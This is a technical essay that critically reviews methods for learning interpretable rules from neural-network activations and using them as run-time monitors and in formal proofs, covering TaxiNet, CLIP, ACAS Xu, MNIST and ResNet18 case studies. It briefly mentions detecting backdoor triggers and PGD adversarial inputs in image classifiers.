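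The evaluation of the guard used 11,108 images, a difficult set on which the network's average errors were 1.185 metres and 7.86 degrees. The guard accepted 9,125 images and rejected 1,983. The share of images with the correct heading class rose from 69.99% to 76%, and the share with the correct position class (out of five) rose from 62.39% to 65.78%.

The published counts also show what the guard rejected:

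| | Correct heading class | Incorrect heading class |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 6,935 | 2,190 |
| Rejected | 840 | 1,143 |

The guard caught 34% of the heading errors and rejected 11% of the correct estimates. For position, it caught about a quarter of the errors. The rules therefore carry real information, since 58% of the rejected images had an incorrect heading class, compared with 30% of all images. But most errors still got through. (The comparison is slightly unfair to the rules, which predict errors above one metre or five degrees and not errors of class.)

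Even these results may be too favourable. In Kadron and colleagues' study, the 11,108 images and the 2,777 test images add up to 13,885, the size of the full dataset. If the rules came from the 11,108 images, the guard would probably do worse on new images.

There is also a problem with taking another picture. Păsăreanu and colleagues modelled the whole taxiing system, including the guard, and found a lower probability of leaving the taxiway and a very small probability of aborting. In their model, every picture has the same 17.9% chance of rejection, whatever happened to the one before. With a limit of ten, the chance that a series of pictures all fail is

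0.179¹⁰ ≈ 0.00000003

But consecutive pictures of a runway are nearly identical. Kadron and colleagues found runs of up to 34 consecutive frames that satisfied the same pattern for a wrong position, and up to 65 for a wrong heading. A guard that used those patterns would abort well before the end of either run. The real probability of aborting could be far higher than the model's, though aborting may be the right response if the network will be wrong for 34 frames in a row.

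### Predicting mistakes at run time

Prophecy has a general version of this guard, which labels each of a network's answers as correct, incorrect or uncertain. The engineer first learns rules for correct and incorrect answers at several layers. For a new input, the tool counts how many rules of each kind the input satisfies and chooses the label with the larger count, or "uncertain" if the counts are tied. Pinconschi and colleagues explored this use of Prophecy in a 2024 comparative study of methods for evaluating networks in deployment.

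The vote count treats the layers as independent, although they can be very similar. In Gopinath and colleagues' example, the tool learns rules from the values both before and after each dense layer's activation function. The second set of values is computed directly from the first, so two matching votes may provide little more evidence than one. An "uncertain" result means only that the votes are tied, not that the input is unlike the training data, and an unfamiliar input can easily receive a unanimous vote.

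A related tool, AntidoteRT, detects inputs that trigger a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker has planted by tampering with the training data. It uses patterns learned from clean and poisoned samples to detect these inputs, then estimates the correct output for them. Because it needs poisoned samples to learn from, a pattern for one attack may not detect another.

To judge a monitor, one needs to know how many mistakes it misses and how often it raises a false alarm. Let p and r be the precision and recall of a rule for mistakes, and let e be the share of the network's answers that are wrong. Then

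share of mistakes missed = 1 − r

share of correct answers that raise an alarm = r · e · (1 − p) / (p · (1 − e))

One of Gopinath and colleagues' rules for predicting when an MNIST network makes a mistake had a precision of 80% and a recall of 30% on test data. The rule misses 70% of the mistakes, but if the network is wrong on 1% of images, it raises a false alarm on fewer than one in a thousand correct answers. It is a useful monitor for some purposes because its warnings are usually right.

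### The trial on CLIP

The MNIST rule came from a layer of 32 neurons, but in their 2025 trial on CLIP, Gopinath and colleagues used a layer with 263,168 activations. CLIP chose the right caption for 98.12% of the 5,173 pictures of cars and trucks they gave it. They learned and tested the rules on 97 images that CLIP had misclassified, which were all or nearly all of its mistakes, and 400 that it had classified correctly.

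The best rule for correct answers and the best rule for mistakes were both perfect on the training images. On new images, their precision was 66.99% and 36.36%. The published percentages fit a test set of 149 images, 100 of which CLIP had classified correctly, and from them one can work out the individual counts:

| | CLIP correct | CLIP wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfies the rule for correct answers | 69 | 34 | 33% |
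| Satisfies the rule for mistakes | 7 | 4 | 36% |
| Satisfies neither | 24 | 11 | 31% |
| All test images | 100 | 49 | 33% |

CLIP was wrong on about a third of the images in every row, so the rules gave practically no information about whether it was right. As a monitor, the rule for mistakes would have missed 45 of the 49 mistakes and raised false alarms on 7 of the 100 correct answers. Raising an alarm whenever the rule for correct answers failed to hold would have caught 15 mistakes, but with 31 false alarms. These results do not support the claim by Gopinath and colleagues that the rules "show potential".

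As with YOLOv4-Tiny, the width of the layer is probably the main reason for the failure. The training set had 348 images, and CLIP was wrong on 48 of them. Take an activation that has nothing to do with whether CLIP is right. The chance that the five images with its lowest values are all mistakes is

(48 × 47 × 46 × 45 × 44) / (348 × 347 × 346 × 345 × 344) ≈ 0.00004

This probability is tiny, but there are 263,168 activations, and a single threshold can isolate five mistakes if they have either the five highest or the five lowest values. We would therefore expect about 22 activations to do this by chance.

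An object's position in the picture may matter here too. CLIP divides each picture into 256 small squares and keeps 1,024 numbers for each, plus another 1,024 for the whole picture, so most conditions in a rule each concern a single square. Averaging over the squares would leave 1,024 variables, few enough that a split of this kind would be unlikely to arise by chance.

Gopinath and colleagues also trained a tree to separate four groups: cars and trucks that CLIP had classified correctly, and cars and trucks that it had misclassified. The rule for correctly classified cars had a precision of 59.09% and a recall of 52%. Accepting every image that CLIP labeled a car would have worked better, with a precision of 64% and a recall of 100%, because CLIP gave that label to 78 test images and 50 of them were cars. Correctly classified cars made up a third of the test images, so the rule did beat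 chance, but only because it had partly learned to tell cars from trucks, which CLIP already did much better.

The rule for mistakes would be even less helpful in ordinary use. Gopinath and colleagues selected for mistakes, which made up a third of the test set, but CLIP's real error rate on these pictures was under 2%. CLIP would misclassify about 188 out of 10,000 ordinary pictures. If the rates in the trial held, the rule would catch 15 of these mistakes and raise about 690 false alarms, so only one warning in 46 would be correct.

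More examples of mistakes would help, but an accurate network produces few of them. At CLIP's error rate, collecting 1,000 mistakes would take about 53,000 labelled pictures of cars and trucks.

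## Proving properties of the regions that rules describe

FGA's developers proposed using feature rules with a solver to rule out failures on untested pictures. An engineer would take a requirement such as "if the feature is present, the output has property Q", replace the feature with the precondition of its rule, and ask a solver whether Q holds for every input that satisfies the precondition. A successful proof would cover only those inputs. In 2023, the developers left this step to future work.

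### From a requirement to a query

The small tree that sorted eight runway images by the activations A and B gave this rule for shadows:

A > 1.9 and B > 1.25 ⇒ shadow present

Suppose that the rest of the network turns these activations into two scores, B + 2 for "slow down" and A for "keep speed", and the higher score wins. (These numbers are invented too.) The requirement is that "keep speed" must never win when there is a shadow. Replacing the shadow with the rule's precondition gives

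for every A and B: A > 1.9 and B > 1.25 ⇒ B + 2 ≥ A

A solver would find a counterexample here, such as A = 3.5 and B = 1.4, for which "keep speed" scores 3.5 and "slow down" 3.4.

This query does not refer to shadows or pixels. It involves only the layers after the one that the rule describes, so it can be small. After the first of TaxiNet's three dense layers, only 60 hidden neurons remain before the output, a fifth of the number in an ACAS Xu network.

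Without the earlier layers, the verifier can't exclude activations in a box that no picture produces. For example, the neurons ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) are never both positive, but a box can require both to lie between 1 and 2. A proof that covers such impossible cases is still valid, but a counterexample among them doesn't show that any picture violates the property.

According to *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), a solver can answer such a query exactly if the network and both conditions are piecewise linear, as ReLU networks and boxes are. Solvers often save time by calculating bounds that enclose the output. If the bounds are too wide, the solver may fail to prove a true property.

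The output condition can cause trouble as well. TaxiNet's estimate has to be within one metre of the true position, which differs from picture to picture. A region of activations has no single true position, so a solver cannot calculate the error. Gopinath and colleagues had the same difficulty with a network that predicts the noise of an aerofoil from five measurements. They learned rules for outputs within 0.192 of the right answer, then replaced this condition with a fixed range for the solver to check:

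min − 0.192 < f(x) < max + 0.192

Here min and max are the lowest and highest outputs among the training inputs that satisfy the rule. This property is much weaker. If TaxiNet's estimates for pictures with a centre line ran from 5 metres left to 5 metres right, a similar range would accept "5 metres right" for an aircraft 5 metres to the left. Substitution works better for requirements that restrict the output in the same way whenever the feature is present, such as "if the aircraft is left of the line, the estimate must be left of the line" or the requirement that a car must not accelerate when another vehicle is close in front.

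FGA's developers also suggested using a solver to check whether the regions for two features overlap, which might reveal that the network has confused them. But overlap alone is weak evidence of confusion. Two boxes at the same layer overlap unless they put incompatible bounds on some neuron, so the boxes for rules that test different neurons always overlap. Two features can also occur together, as when a real runway has both a shadow and skid marks.

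### Prophecy's procedure

Prophecy includes a check of this kind, using Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, for rules about the network's own output, such as "the network outputs 5". For a class c, Prophecy picks the rule with the largest support and collects the training inputs that satisfy it. It records the lowest and highest value of each pixel among these inputs, and does the same for each neuron in the rule's layer. These ranges form one box around the inputs and another around their activations.

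Prophecy then puts a question to Marabou for each rival class c′:

is there an input x in both boxes for which c′ scores higher than c?

If Marabou returns "unsatisfiable", c′ cannot beat c anywhere in the region, so Prophecy rules out c′. If it returns "satisfiable", it also supplies a counterexample. If it times out, the result is inconclusive. Once Prophecy has ruled out every alternative to c, it has proved that the network outputs c throughout the region.

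That region is smaller than the one the rule describes. In the runway example, images 4, 5 and 6 support the shadow rule, and the box around their activations is

2.8 ≤ A ≤ 3.6 and 1.7 ≤ B ≤ 2.9

Inside the box, "keep speed" scores at most 3.6 and "slow down" at least 3.7, so the proof succeeds. But the earlier counterexample, A = 3.5 and B = 1.4, still satisfies the rule and lies just outside the box. One advantage of the tighter box is that it excludes extreme values such as B = 50.

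If Marabou finds a counterexample or runs out of time, Prophecy shrinks the region and tries again with the remaining rivals. It first fixes every activation in the layer at its value for one supporting input, and if that fails, it fixes the pixels too. Gopinath and colleagues point out that the last attempt must succeed, so the procedure always ends. The attempt before it should also succeed in a plain feedforward network, because the later layers receive only this layer's activations. Fixing those activations fixes the output, which is already c for the chosen input. An engineer can therefore learn something new only from the attempt on the full boxes.

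A proof that a property holds in a region means little unless the reader knows how large the region is. Prophecy has an option that calculates how much of a dataset the proved regions cover, and engineers should report that figure with every proof.

The 2019 version shrank its regions less drastically. When Gopinath and colleagues found a counterexample to an on/off pattern, they added to the pattern every neuron in the layer whose state was the same for all the supporting inputs. This makes the region smaller without losing any of those inputs. They fixed the on/off state of the whole layer to match one input only if the proof failed again, and even that usually leaves a region rather than a single point.

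They also considered adding the counterexamples to the training data and learning a new tree, but this could take many solver calls. It would be even harder for human features, because a person would have to decide whether each counterexample shows a shadow, for example, and an image constructed by a solver may look like noise. The network can label the counterexamples itself only when the postcondition is its own output.

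### Two proofs on MNIST

Gopinath and colleagues describe two runs on an MNIST network with dense layers of 32 and 10 neurons.

| | Rule for digit 5 | Rule for digit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 10 neurons (the class scores) | 32 neurons |
| Support | 4,332 | 917 |
| Recall on test images | 78.18% | 18.44% |
| Proved against | all nine rivals | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 |
| Timed out against | none | 0, 1 and 3 |
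| Time | 15 seconds | 20 minutes |

The proof for 5 is less impressive than it looks, because the rule is about the class scores themselves. It requires the score for 5 to be above 2,202.6 and the scores of eight other digits to be at most 1,778.3, so any input that satisfies the rule scores higher for 5 than for those eight. A solver is needed only to compare 5 with 9, whose score can be as high as 2,664. Marabou showed that 9 never has the highest score inside the boxes.

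Gopinath and colleagues learned the rule for 5 from images that the network had classified correctly, so its postcondition is both that the network outputs 5 and that the image really shows a 5. Marabou could check only the first part. The evidence for the second part is that the rule made no errors on the test images.

The rule for 2 is a harder test because its layer comes before the class scores. The partial result still guarantees that no input in the region can be classified as any digit from 4 to 9. The checks for 0, 1 and 3 timed out, so those digits remain unresolved, and there may well be a counterexample. On test images the rule's precision was 94.66%, so about one in 19 of the images that satisfied it was not a correctly recognised 2. Some of these images may lie outside the boxes and so would not contradict a proof.

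It is possible to estimate how many new images the boxes contain. Suppose that a new image satisfies the rule and comes from the same source as the n supporting images. For any one pixel, it is no more likely than the others to have the highest value, so the chance that it exceeds them all is at most 1/(n + 1). The same is true of the lowest value. Adding up these chances for k pixels and neurons gives

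chance that the new image is outside the boxes ≤ 2k / (n + 1)

For the digit 5, k is 794 and n is 4,332, so at most 37% of such images fall outside. For the digit 2, the formula gives a bound above 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

The problem is much worse for photographs. The driving pictures mentioned earlier have 691,200 numbers each. With 200 supporting pictures, a new one would be out of range at almost 6,900 of them if no two values were equal. Equal values are common in real pictures and reduce this count, but even at a hundredth of it, practically every new photograph would fall outside the box. For photographs it would be better to bound only the activations and accept some false alarms.

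### Splitting a proof at a layer

Patterns at a middle layer can also make an ordinary proof cheaper. Suppose that an engineer wants to prove A ⇒ B, where A is a condition on the input and B a condition on the output. If σ is a pattern at a middle layer, it is enough to prove

A ⇒ σ and σ ⇒ B

Proving A ⇒ σ involves only the layers up to σ, and proving σ ⇒ B involves only the layers after it. Because the number of on/off combinations doubles with each neuron, two smaller proofs can be far quicker than one large one. The engineer can also reuse the proof of σ ⇒ B for any other requirement with the same B.

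In 2019, Gopinath and colleagues tried this on an ACAS Xu network with six hidden layers of 50 neurons. They chose three requirements, each stating that the advisory must be "clear of conflict" throughout some range of distances, angles and speeds. The same pattern at the fifth layer was the best choice for all three.

| Requirement | Training inputs covered by the pattern | Reluplex alone | With patterns |
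|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 195 of 195 | 31 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 2 | 5,276 of 7,618 | no result after 12 hours | 1 hour for the covered part; longest job on the rest 2 hours 10 minutes |
| 3 | 256 of 441 | 5 hours | 6 minutes for the covered part; longest job on the rest 1 hour 30 minutes |

The proof of the first requirement followed the scheme exactly. Reluplex could not prove σ ⇒ B for the original pattern, so Gopinath and colleagues strengthened the pattern until it constrained 48 of the layer's 50 neurons. With the stronger pattern, proving σ ⇒ B took five minutes and proving A ⇒ σ took two.

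For the other two requirements, A ⇒ σ was false, since the pattern missed about a third of the training inputs in one region and two fifths in the other. Gopinath and colleagues therefore divided each region. For every input the pattern covered, they recorded the on/off states of all the neurons up to the fifth layer, and proved the requirement separately for each combination of states. They then split up the rest of the region and checked it with Reluplex too.

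These results are encouraging, but the times are not quite comparable. The jobs for requirements 2 and 3 ran in parallel, and the table gives the time for the longest job on the remainder, not the total computing time. Reluplex alone might also have been faster if the region had been cut into pieces. The seven minutes for requirement 1 exclude the four and a half minutes it took to learn the patterns for the whole network.

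The number of pieces can also become a problem. In another experiment on this network, Gopinath and colleagues proved 3,600 pieces of the fifth-layer pattern, which took about a minute each on average and about 60 hours of solver time in total. These pieces contained 5,532 of the pattern's 109,417 supporting inputs, about 5%.

On the other hand, a box-shaped piece of an ACAS Xu pattern can be written as a statement that a pilot could understand, unlike a box around the pixels of a photograph. For example, for an intruder with a fixed speed and heading, the network outputs "clear of conflict" whenever the distance is between 31,900 and 37,976 feet, the intruder's direction is between 1.684 and 2.5133 radians, and one's own speed is between 414.3 and 506.86 feet per second.

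All three proofs are complete because A is a formula about distances, angles and speeds. A solver can check whether A ⇒ σ and, if the implication fails, search the part of A that σ misses. It can do neither when A is a statement like "there is a shadow in the picture".

### What a proof leaves uncovered

An FGA rule is an implication in the wrong direction for this purpose. It states that if the activations are in the region, the feature is present. A proof of the requirement needs the converse, that if the feature is present, the activations are in the region:

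feature present ⇒ activations in the region ⇒ output has property Q

The solver proves the second implication. The first is a claim about images, and recall measures how often it holds. Precision measures how often the rule's own implication holds, but the argument doesn't use that implication, so the most precise rule may be a poor choice for a proof. FGA's developers did not discuss this difference, but it follows from the definitions.

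In the runway example, the network violates the requirement on an already labelled image, even though the proof is correct. The proof covers only the box around images 4, 5 and 6. Image 8 also has a shadow, but the rule misses it. Image 8's activations are A = 2.6 and B = 0.5, so "keep speed" scores 2.6 and "slow down" scores only 2.5.

If a solver proves Q for the whole region of a rule, the most that follows for the feature is

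share of inputs with the feature that violate Q ≤ 1 − recall

Formica and colleagues measured an average recall of about 60% on the main MNIST network. At that recall, a proof would miss almost 40% of the inputs that have the feature, and the network could fail on all of them. Joining ten rules, as they did with EFGA, would reduce the missed share to about 15% but would require a separate proof for each box. Boxes drawn around the supporting inputs, as in Prophecy, would cover a smaller share than the rules themselves.

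This is a very weak statement about how often the network fails. If an engineer runs the network on six randomly chosen images with the feature and it satisfies Q on all six, the failure rate is below 40% at the 95% confidence level. Nineteen images without a failure would lower that bound to 15%, matching a proof with 85% recall. The recall is also estimated from labelled images, so the conclusion about the feature is statistical even though the solver's result is exact.

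Unlike a sample, a proof covers every input in the region, including rare ones and ones that an attacker has designed. It also lets engineers concentrate their testing on the inputs that the rule misses. For example, if the recall is 60% and the network makes no errors on 1,000 of the missed images, the failure rate among missed images is below about 0.3%. The rate among all images with the feature is then below about 0.4 × 0.3%, or 0.12%. Without the proof, engineers would need to test about 2,500 images without an error to reach the same bound.

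Low precision, by contrast, means that the region contains inputs without the feature, so the solver has to prove Q for them as well. This does no harm if the proof succeeds, but it may make the proof impossible. TaxiNet's rule for a visible centre line has 100% recall, which is ideal for a proof, but it also accepts more than half of the pictures without a line. TaxiNet does poorly on those, so a requirement for accurate estimates would probably fail somewhere in the region.

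An engineer could raise recall by taking every picture that does not satisfy a rule for the feature's absence. This would leave out a picture with a vehicle only if the picture wrongly satisfied the "vehicle absent" rule. Judging by the published figures for YOLOv4-Tiny, the resulting region would contain about 97% of the pictures with a vehicle, compared with 59% for the "vehicle present" rule. However, it would also contain 69% of the pictures without one. No solver could prove that a driving network never accelerates in such a region, because the network should accelerate on an empty road.

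Sometimes an engineer needs only a proof about the region. In 2019, Gopinath and colleagues used rules to skip a network's later layers. If the activations at a middle layer satisfied a rule for some class, their program returned that class immediately. On an MNIST network with eight hidden layers, this cut running time by 22%, while accuracy fell from 99.43% to 99.03%. They had checked these rules only on data. Proved rules would cause no loss of accuracy, and the engineer would not need to know what feature a rule stood for.

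### The search for a complete proof

As of December 2026, no published proof seems to link a human-understandable feature, through an FGA rule, to a requirement on the output. FGA's developers wrote in 2023 that they planned to use Marabou for this. The 2025 paper on Prophecy lists formal verification among the uses of feature rules, but its own proofs concern predicted classes. Formica and colleagues evaluated their rules by precision and recall.

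*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) pursues the same goal with a second network instead of a rule over the driving network's activations. In its example, a car must slow down as soon as a stop sign appears in the front camera. The second network is trained to recognise stop signs, and the property to verify becomes "if the second network detects a stop sign, the first network slows the car down". A network trained for this one task may well have a higher recall than a rule that depends on what the driving network happens to represent. But the solver has to handle both networks at once, and the proof still does not cover stop signs that the second network misses. The paper suggests that regulators might one day supply such networks as references, which would at least give everyone the same definition of a stop sign.

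The closest published work to a proof in human terms is by Mangal and colleagues, who used a vision-language model to define concepts such as "wheels" and, in one variant, took their regions from Prophecy-style patterns. The specifications they report state which concepts should be present given the network's output. For example, if the network outputs "truck", wheels should be more strongly present than wings. A safety requirement usually does the reverse, stating what the network must do given what is in the picture. The properties Mangal and colleagues checked held only in small regions, and each box with no violations contained a single input.

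## Specifications written in words with a vision-language model

With a vision-language model, an engineer can define a feature by typing a phrase instead of labelling images. CLIP, the model behind most of this research, has an image encoder and a text encoder. CLIP's developers trained them on captioned images so that a picture and its caption would get vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual measure of agreement is cosine similarity:

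cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. CLIP can classify a picture without training examples of the classes, a technique called zero-shot classification. It compares the picture with one caption per class, such as "an image of a truck", and picks the class whose caption is most similar.

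### Turning a phrase into a direction

Mangal and colleagues do the same with concepts, their word for features such as "wheels" or "metallic". Different captions for one concept give slightly different vectors, so they insert the concept into about 70 templates, such as "a blurry photo of a …", and average the resulting vectors. They measure the strength of a concept in a picture as the cosine similarity between this average, q, and the picture's vector.

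So far this describes only how CLIP represents the picture. To examine another network, one needs a way to carry its internal vectors into CLIP's space. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, found that a very simple map often works. Let f_enc(x) be the vector that the tested network's encoder produces for image x, and g(x) the vector from CLIP's image encoder. One runs many images through both and finds the matrix M and the vector d that minimise the average of

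‖M f_enc(x) + d − g(x)‖²

This affine map needs images but no concept labels, and a single map serves for every phrase. The strength of a concept in the tested network is then

cos(M f_enc(x) + d, q)

A more flexible map might fit better, but it could also change the meaning of the vectors, so Moayeri and colleagues used only affine maps.

They aligned many networks trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and the map often predicted more than 60% of the variation in the target vectors (an R² above 0.6). They also used the aligned vectors of one network to predict human-labelled attributes from text alone. On average, a picture with an attribute scored higher than a picture without it about 80% of the time. Colours worked well, sometimes better than with CLIP's own image encoder, but most networks recognised digits only slightly more often than chance. Digits gave FGA some of its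 best results, but they would be a poor choice of concept for these networks.

### The language Con_spec

Mangal and colleagues designed a small formal language, Con_spec, for requirements about concepts. Its strength predicate, written "wheels > ears", is true of an image if "wheels" is stronger in it than "ears". Another predicate, predict(truck), is true if the network outputs "truck". Engineers can combine these predicates with "and", "or" and "not", as in this specification:

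predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears

Suppose the network classifies a picture as a truck and the strengths are 0.27 for wheels and 0.21 for ears. The picture satisfies the specification, but it would be a counterexample if the strengths were swapped. If the network classifies the picture as a cat, the specification holds whatever the strengths are.

The comparison is relative, so "wheels > ears" can hold for a picture without wheels. Even in a photograph of an empty sea, one of the two concepts will score higher than the other.

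Con_spec also has a predicate for presence, hasCon. An image has a concept if that concept is stronger than every other concept on a list. If the list contained all concepts, no image could have both wheels and metal, because each would have to be stronger than the other. A requirement that began "if the image has wheels and is metallic" would then be trivially true of every image. Mangal and colleagues therefore usually compare a concept only with concepts that are irrelevant to the image. The engineer has to choose these irrelevant concepts well, since "has wheels" may mean no more than "looks more like wheels than like ears, a beak or a tail".

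### Checking only the last part of the network

A specification has to hold for every input in some set B. Mangal and colleagues proved that a solver needs to examine only the network's head and not its encoder. Their theorem states that, for any specification e,

f satisfies e on B ⇔ f_head satisfies e on f_enc(B)

Here f_enc(B) is the set of vectors that the encoder produces from inputs in B. The proof uses the fact that the network's output and the strength of every concept depend on the image x only through the vector w = f_enc(x). Each predicate therefore has the same truth value for x as for w, and so does any combination of predicates joined with "and", "or" and "not".

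To check the truck specification, a solver looks for a vector w for which "truck" wins although ears are stronger than wheels. The head in the case study is a single linear layer, so the score for class k is a_k · w + b_k. "Truck" wins if

(a_truck − a_k) · w + (b_truck − b_k) ≥ 0 for every other class k

These conditions are linear. The cosines look harder, because they involve the length of the mapped vector z = Mw + d, which is not a linear function of w. But the same length appears on both sides of the comparison:

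(z · q_ears) / (‖z‖ ‖q_ears‖) > (z · q_wheels) / (‖z‖ ‖q_wheels‖)

Multiplying both sides by ‖z‖ removes it. The text vectors don't depend on the image, so one can calculate the fixed vector

u = q_ears / ‖q_ears‖ − q_wheels / ‖q_wheels‖

and the condition becomes z · u > 0. Substituting Mw + d for z gives

(Mᵀu) · w + d · u > 0

This is one linear inequality in w. The whole problem is a linear program, which solvers handle quickly even with thousands of unknowns. This one has 512 unknowns, each with a lower and an upper bound, plus nine inequalities for the rival classes and one for the concepts. The solver SCIP took no more than a few seconds on any specification.

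The length cancels only because the predicate compares two concepts in the same image. A condition such as "the strength of wheels is above 0.3" would still contain the length, so it would not be linear. A head with several layers would also need a more powerful solver.

Mangal and colleagues also measure how badly a specification can fail, by finding the largest possible value ε of z · u. A positive ε means a violation. Suppose that w has two entries, that the map leaves them unchanged, and that "wheels" points along the first and "ears" along the second. Let the score for "truck" be 2w₁ and the score for its only rival, "cat", be w₂. In the box

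1 ≤ w₁ ≤ 4 and 0 ≤ w₂ ≤ 3

the worst case is w = (1.5, 3), where truck just ties with cat and ε = 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. If the lower bound on w₁ were 3.2, wheels would always be stronger than ears, and the specification would hold throughout the box.

The calculation leaves out the length of z, so a larger ε can come from longer vectors as well as from a worse confusion of concepts. This means ε is not the difference between the two cosine similarities, which is only about 0.45 in this example.

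### Trucks and cars

The case study used RIVAL10, a set of 26,000 photographs in ten classes, with human labels for 18 attributes such as "wheels", "wet" and "floppy ears". Mangal and colleagues counted an attribute as relevant to a class if more than 70% of that class's training images had it. Trucks have six relevant attributes: wheels, text, metallic, rectangular, long and tall. Pairing each of these with each of the 12 irrelevant attributes gives 72 predicates for trucks, and the same procedure gives 522 for all ten classes. In practice, domain experts would write the predicates themselves.

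The tested network, ResNet18, had an accuracy of 96.73%. CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on the same test images was 98.79%. The map from ResNet18 to CLIP had an R² of 0.786 on test images, so it did not account for about a fifth of the variation in CLIP's vectors.

Before attempting any proofs, Mangal and colleagues measured how often images of each class satisfied that class's predicates. The rates for trucks were high except for predicates involving text. For the proofs, they kept only predicates that held for more than 95% of the relevant training images. When they tested CLIP itself, this left 37 of the 72 truck predicates and 32 of the 45 car predicates.

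They also had to choose the region to check, since most possible inputs are noise. They tried three ways of drawing a box in the space of ResNet18's 512-number vectors:

- around all images that the network assigned to the class;
- around only those that it classified correctly;
- around the images that satisfied each of several Prophecy-style activation patterns, which gave 11 boxes for trucks and 10 for cars.

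Violations were largest in the box around all images of a class, smaller for correctly classified images, and smallest in the pattern boxes. For trucks, "rectangular > patterned" came closest to holding, while "wheels > coloured eyes" failed by a wide margin. Different pattern boxes satisfied different specifications. The only boxes without violations were the three that held a single input, two for trucks and one for cars.

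Mangal and colleagues expected fewer violations where the network is right, and they interpret the results as confirming this. But the correctly classified images are a subset of all the images assigned to the class, so their box lies inside the larger one. The worst violation in a box can never exceed the worst violation in a box that contains it, so the two boxes would have ranked the same way even if correctness made no difference. A box around the same number of randomly chosen images would be a fairer comparison.

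The counterexamples are also unlikely to resemble photographs. A linear program always has a worst case at a corner of the region, where at least as many constraints as unknowns reach their limits. With 512 unknowns and nine class inequalities, at least 503 of the numbers in w must equal their lowest or highest values across the sample images. Real photographs don't produce such vectors. Mangal and colleagues say that many violations seem to come from noise in the region and not from the network.

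Their test of CLIP itself had a similar problem. They drew boxes around the average vector for each class, extending 0.25, 1 or 2 standard deviations in each direction. The solver found a counterexample in every case, and the largest violations grew from about 0.3 in the smallest boxes to about 6 in the largest. Yet even the largest boxes may contain few real images. If the 512 numbers were independent and normally distributed, only about one image in 20 billion would fall inside. They are not independent, so the true share is higher, but a box can leave out most photographs and still contain many counterexamples.

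Mangal and colleagues' conclusion that proofs are possible "even for very large models such as ResNet or CLIP" is true only in a limited sense. They ran the solver on only ResNet18's last layer, which has 5,130 of the network's roughly 11 million parameters. The other layers affected the proof only through the sample images used to draw the box.

### Concept heatmaps

The same predicates are useful without a solver. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (Hu, Gopinath and colleagues, 2025) uses the same network, map and dataset to look for faults. Its main tool, the semantic heatmap, is a grid with the 18 concepts along both sides. Each cell stands for one predicate, such as "wheels > ears". For a single image, the cell contains 1 if the predicate is true and 0 if false. For a group of images, it contains the share that satisfy the predicate. Subtracting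 one group's heatmap from another's and ignoring the signs gives a differential heatmap, which shows where the groups differ.

The grid's 324 cells contain only 153 separate comparisons, because no concept is stronger than itself and "wheels > ears" determines "ears > wheels". For a single image, the heatmap is a ranking of the 18 concepts by strength.

ResNet18 correctly classified 474 of the 502 truck images in the test set. The heatmap for these 474 images looked sensible, with high values for most of the relevant predicates, although the network had trouble with text and with "metallic > tail". Hu and colleagues then compared this heatmap with those of misclassified trucks.

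### Encoder or head?

When ResNet18 makes a mistake, its encoder may have misrepresented the image, or its head may have misclassified a good representation. Hu and colleagues separate these cases by using CLIP as a reference. They take a misclassified image that CLIP classifies correctly, map ResNet18's vector for that image into CLIP's space, and apply zero-shot classification to the mapped vector. They call the mistake an encoder error if the result is wrong and a head error if it is right, since the encoder then seems to have preserved the necessary information.

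For example, ResNet18 classified one ship as a frog, and its mapped vector also came out as "frog", although CLIP recognised a ship when given the image directly. Mangal and colleagues had used such a case, along with a plane mistaken for a ship, as evidence that the map does not match the two spaces perfectly. This mismatch is useful for debugging, because a mapped vector that always equalled CLIP's own could never reveal an encoder error.

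ResNet18 misclassified 163 test images, and CLIP was right about 145 of them. Hu and colleagues attributed 61 of these mistakes to the encoder and 84 to the head. To test the method, they damaged parts of the network by randomising some of its weights:

| Damaged part | Encoder errors | Head errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61 | 84 |
| Two neurons in each convolutional layer of the encoder | 4,271 | 405 |
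| Final layer (the head) | 101 | 4,571 |
| One block of layers inside the encoder | 1,183 | 3,064 |

The method found the right part in more than 90% of cases when the damage was spread through the encoder or confined to the head. But it wrongly attributed 72% of the mistakes to the head when the damage was in a single encoder block, which Hu and colleagues call surprising. When they redrew the boundary so that the block belonged to the head, the number of encoder errors fell to 438, as it should have. An engineer looking for a local fault could still easily start in the wrong place.

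An imperfect map could produce apparent encoder errors. The table allows a rough check, because damaging the head changes neither the encoder nor the map. The 101 encoder errors in that row are images on which the mapped vector and CLIP disagree. The undamaged network classified at least 40 of them correctly, about 1% of all the images it got right. Of its 145 mistakes, 61 (42%) were counted as encoder errors. If the map failed at random, the two shares would be similar, so most of the 61 probably reflect something wrong in the encoder.

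The label "head error" is more doubtful. It means that another linear classifier, built from the map and CLIP's text vectors, gets the right answer from the same activations. Judging by the published counts, that classifier is about as accurate as ResNet18's own head. Two equally accurate classifiers will disagree about borderline images, so replacing the head with the other classifier would fix some mistakes and introduce others.

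The differential heatmaps are based on very few images. Of the 28 misclassified trucks, 22 were usable: eight encoder errors and 14 head errors. The heatmap for encoder errors differed from that of correctly classified trucks by an average of 0.115 per cell, and the one for head errors by 0.077. Hu and colleagues expected the larger difference for encoder errors, because the heatmaps describe the encoder's output. However, smaller groups also differ more by chance, and having eight images instead of 14 would increase random differences by about a third. Hu and colleagues also found differences of 0.25 to 0.45 for several predicates involving wheels or text, and suggest that the network handles these concepts badly. In a group of eight images, differences of that size amount to two to four images.

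### Detecting defects in use

Hu and colleagues also tested heatmaps as a run-time monitor. For each class, they prepared one heatmap from normal images and one from defective inputs that the network had assigned to that class. They rounded each cell to 0 or 1 using a threshold of 0.6. The monitor compares a new image's heatmap with both and raises an alarm if it is closer to the defective one.

One kind of defect was the adversarial input, an image with small changes to its pixels that somebody has chosen to fool the network. A standard attack called PGD, which could change each colour value by at most 8/255 of its range, reduced ResNet18's accuracy to zero. Hu and colleagues classed 93.27% of the resulting mistakes as encoder errors. The monitor's overall results were as follows:

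| Defect | Defective inputs detected | Normal inputs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, limit on each colour value | 67.8% | 79.2% |
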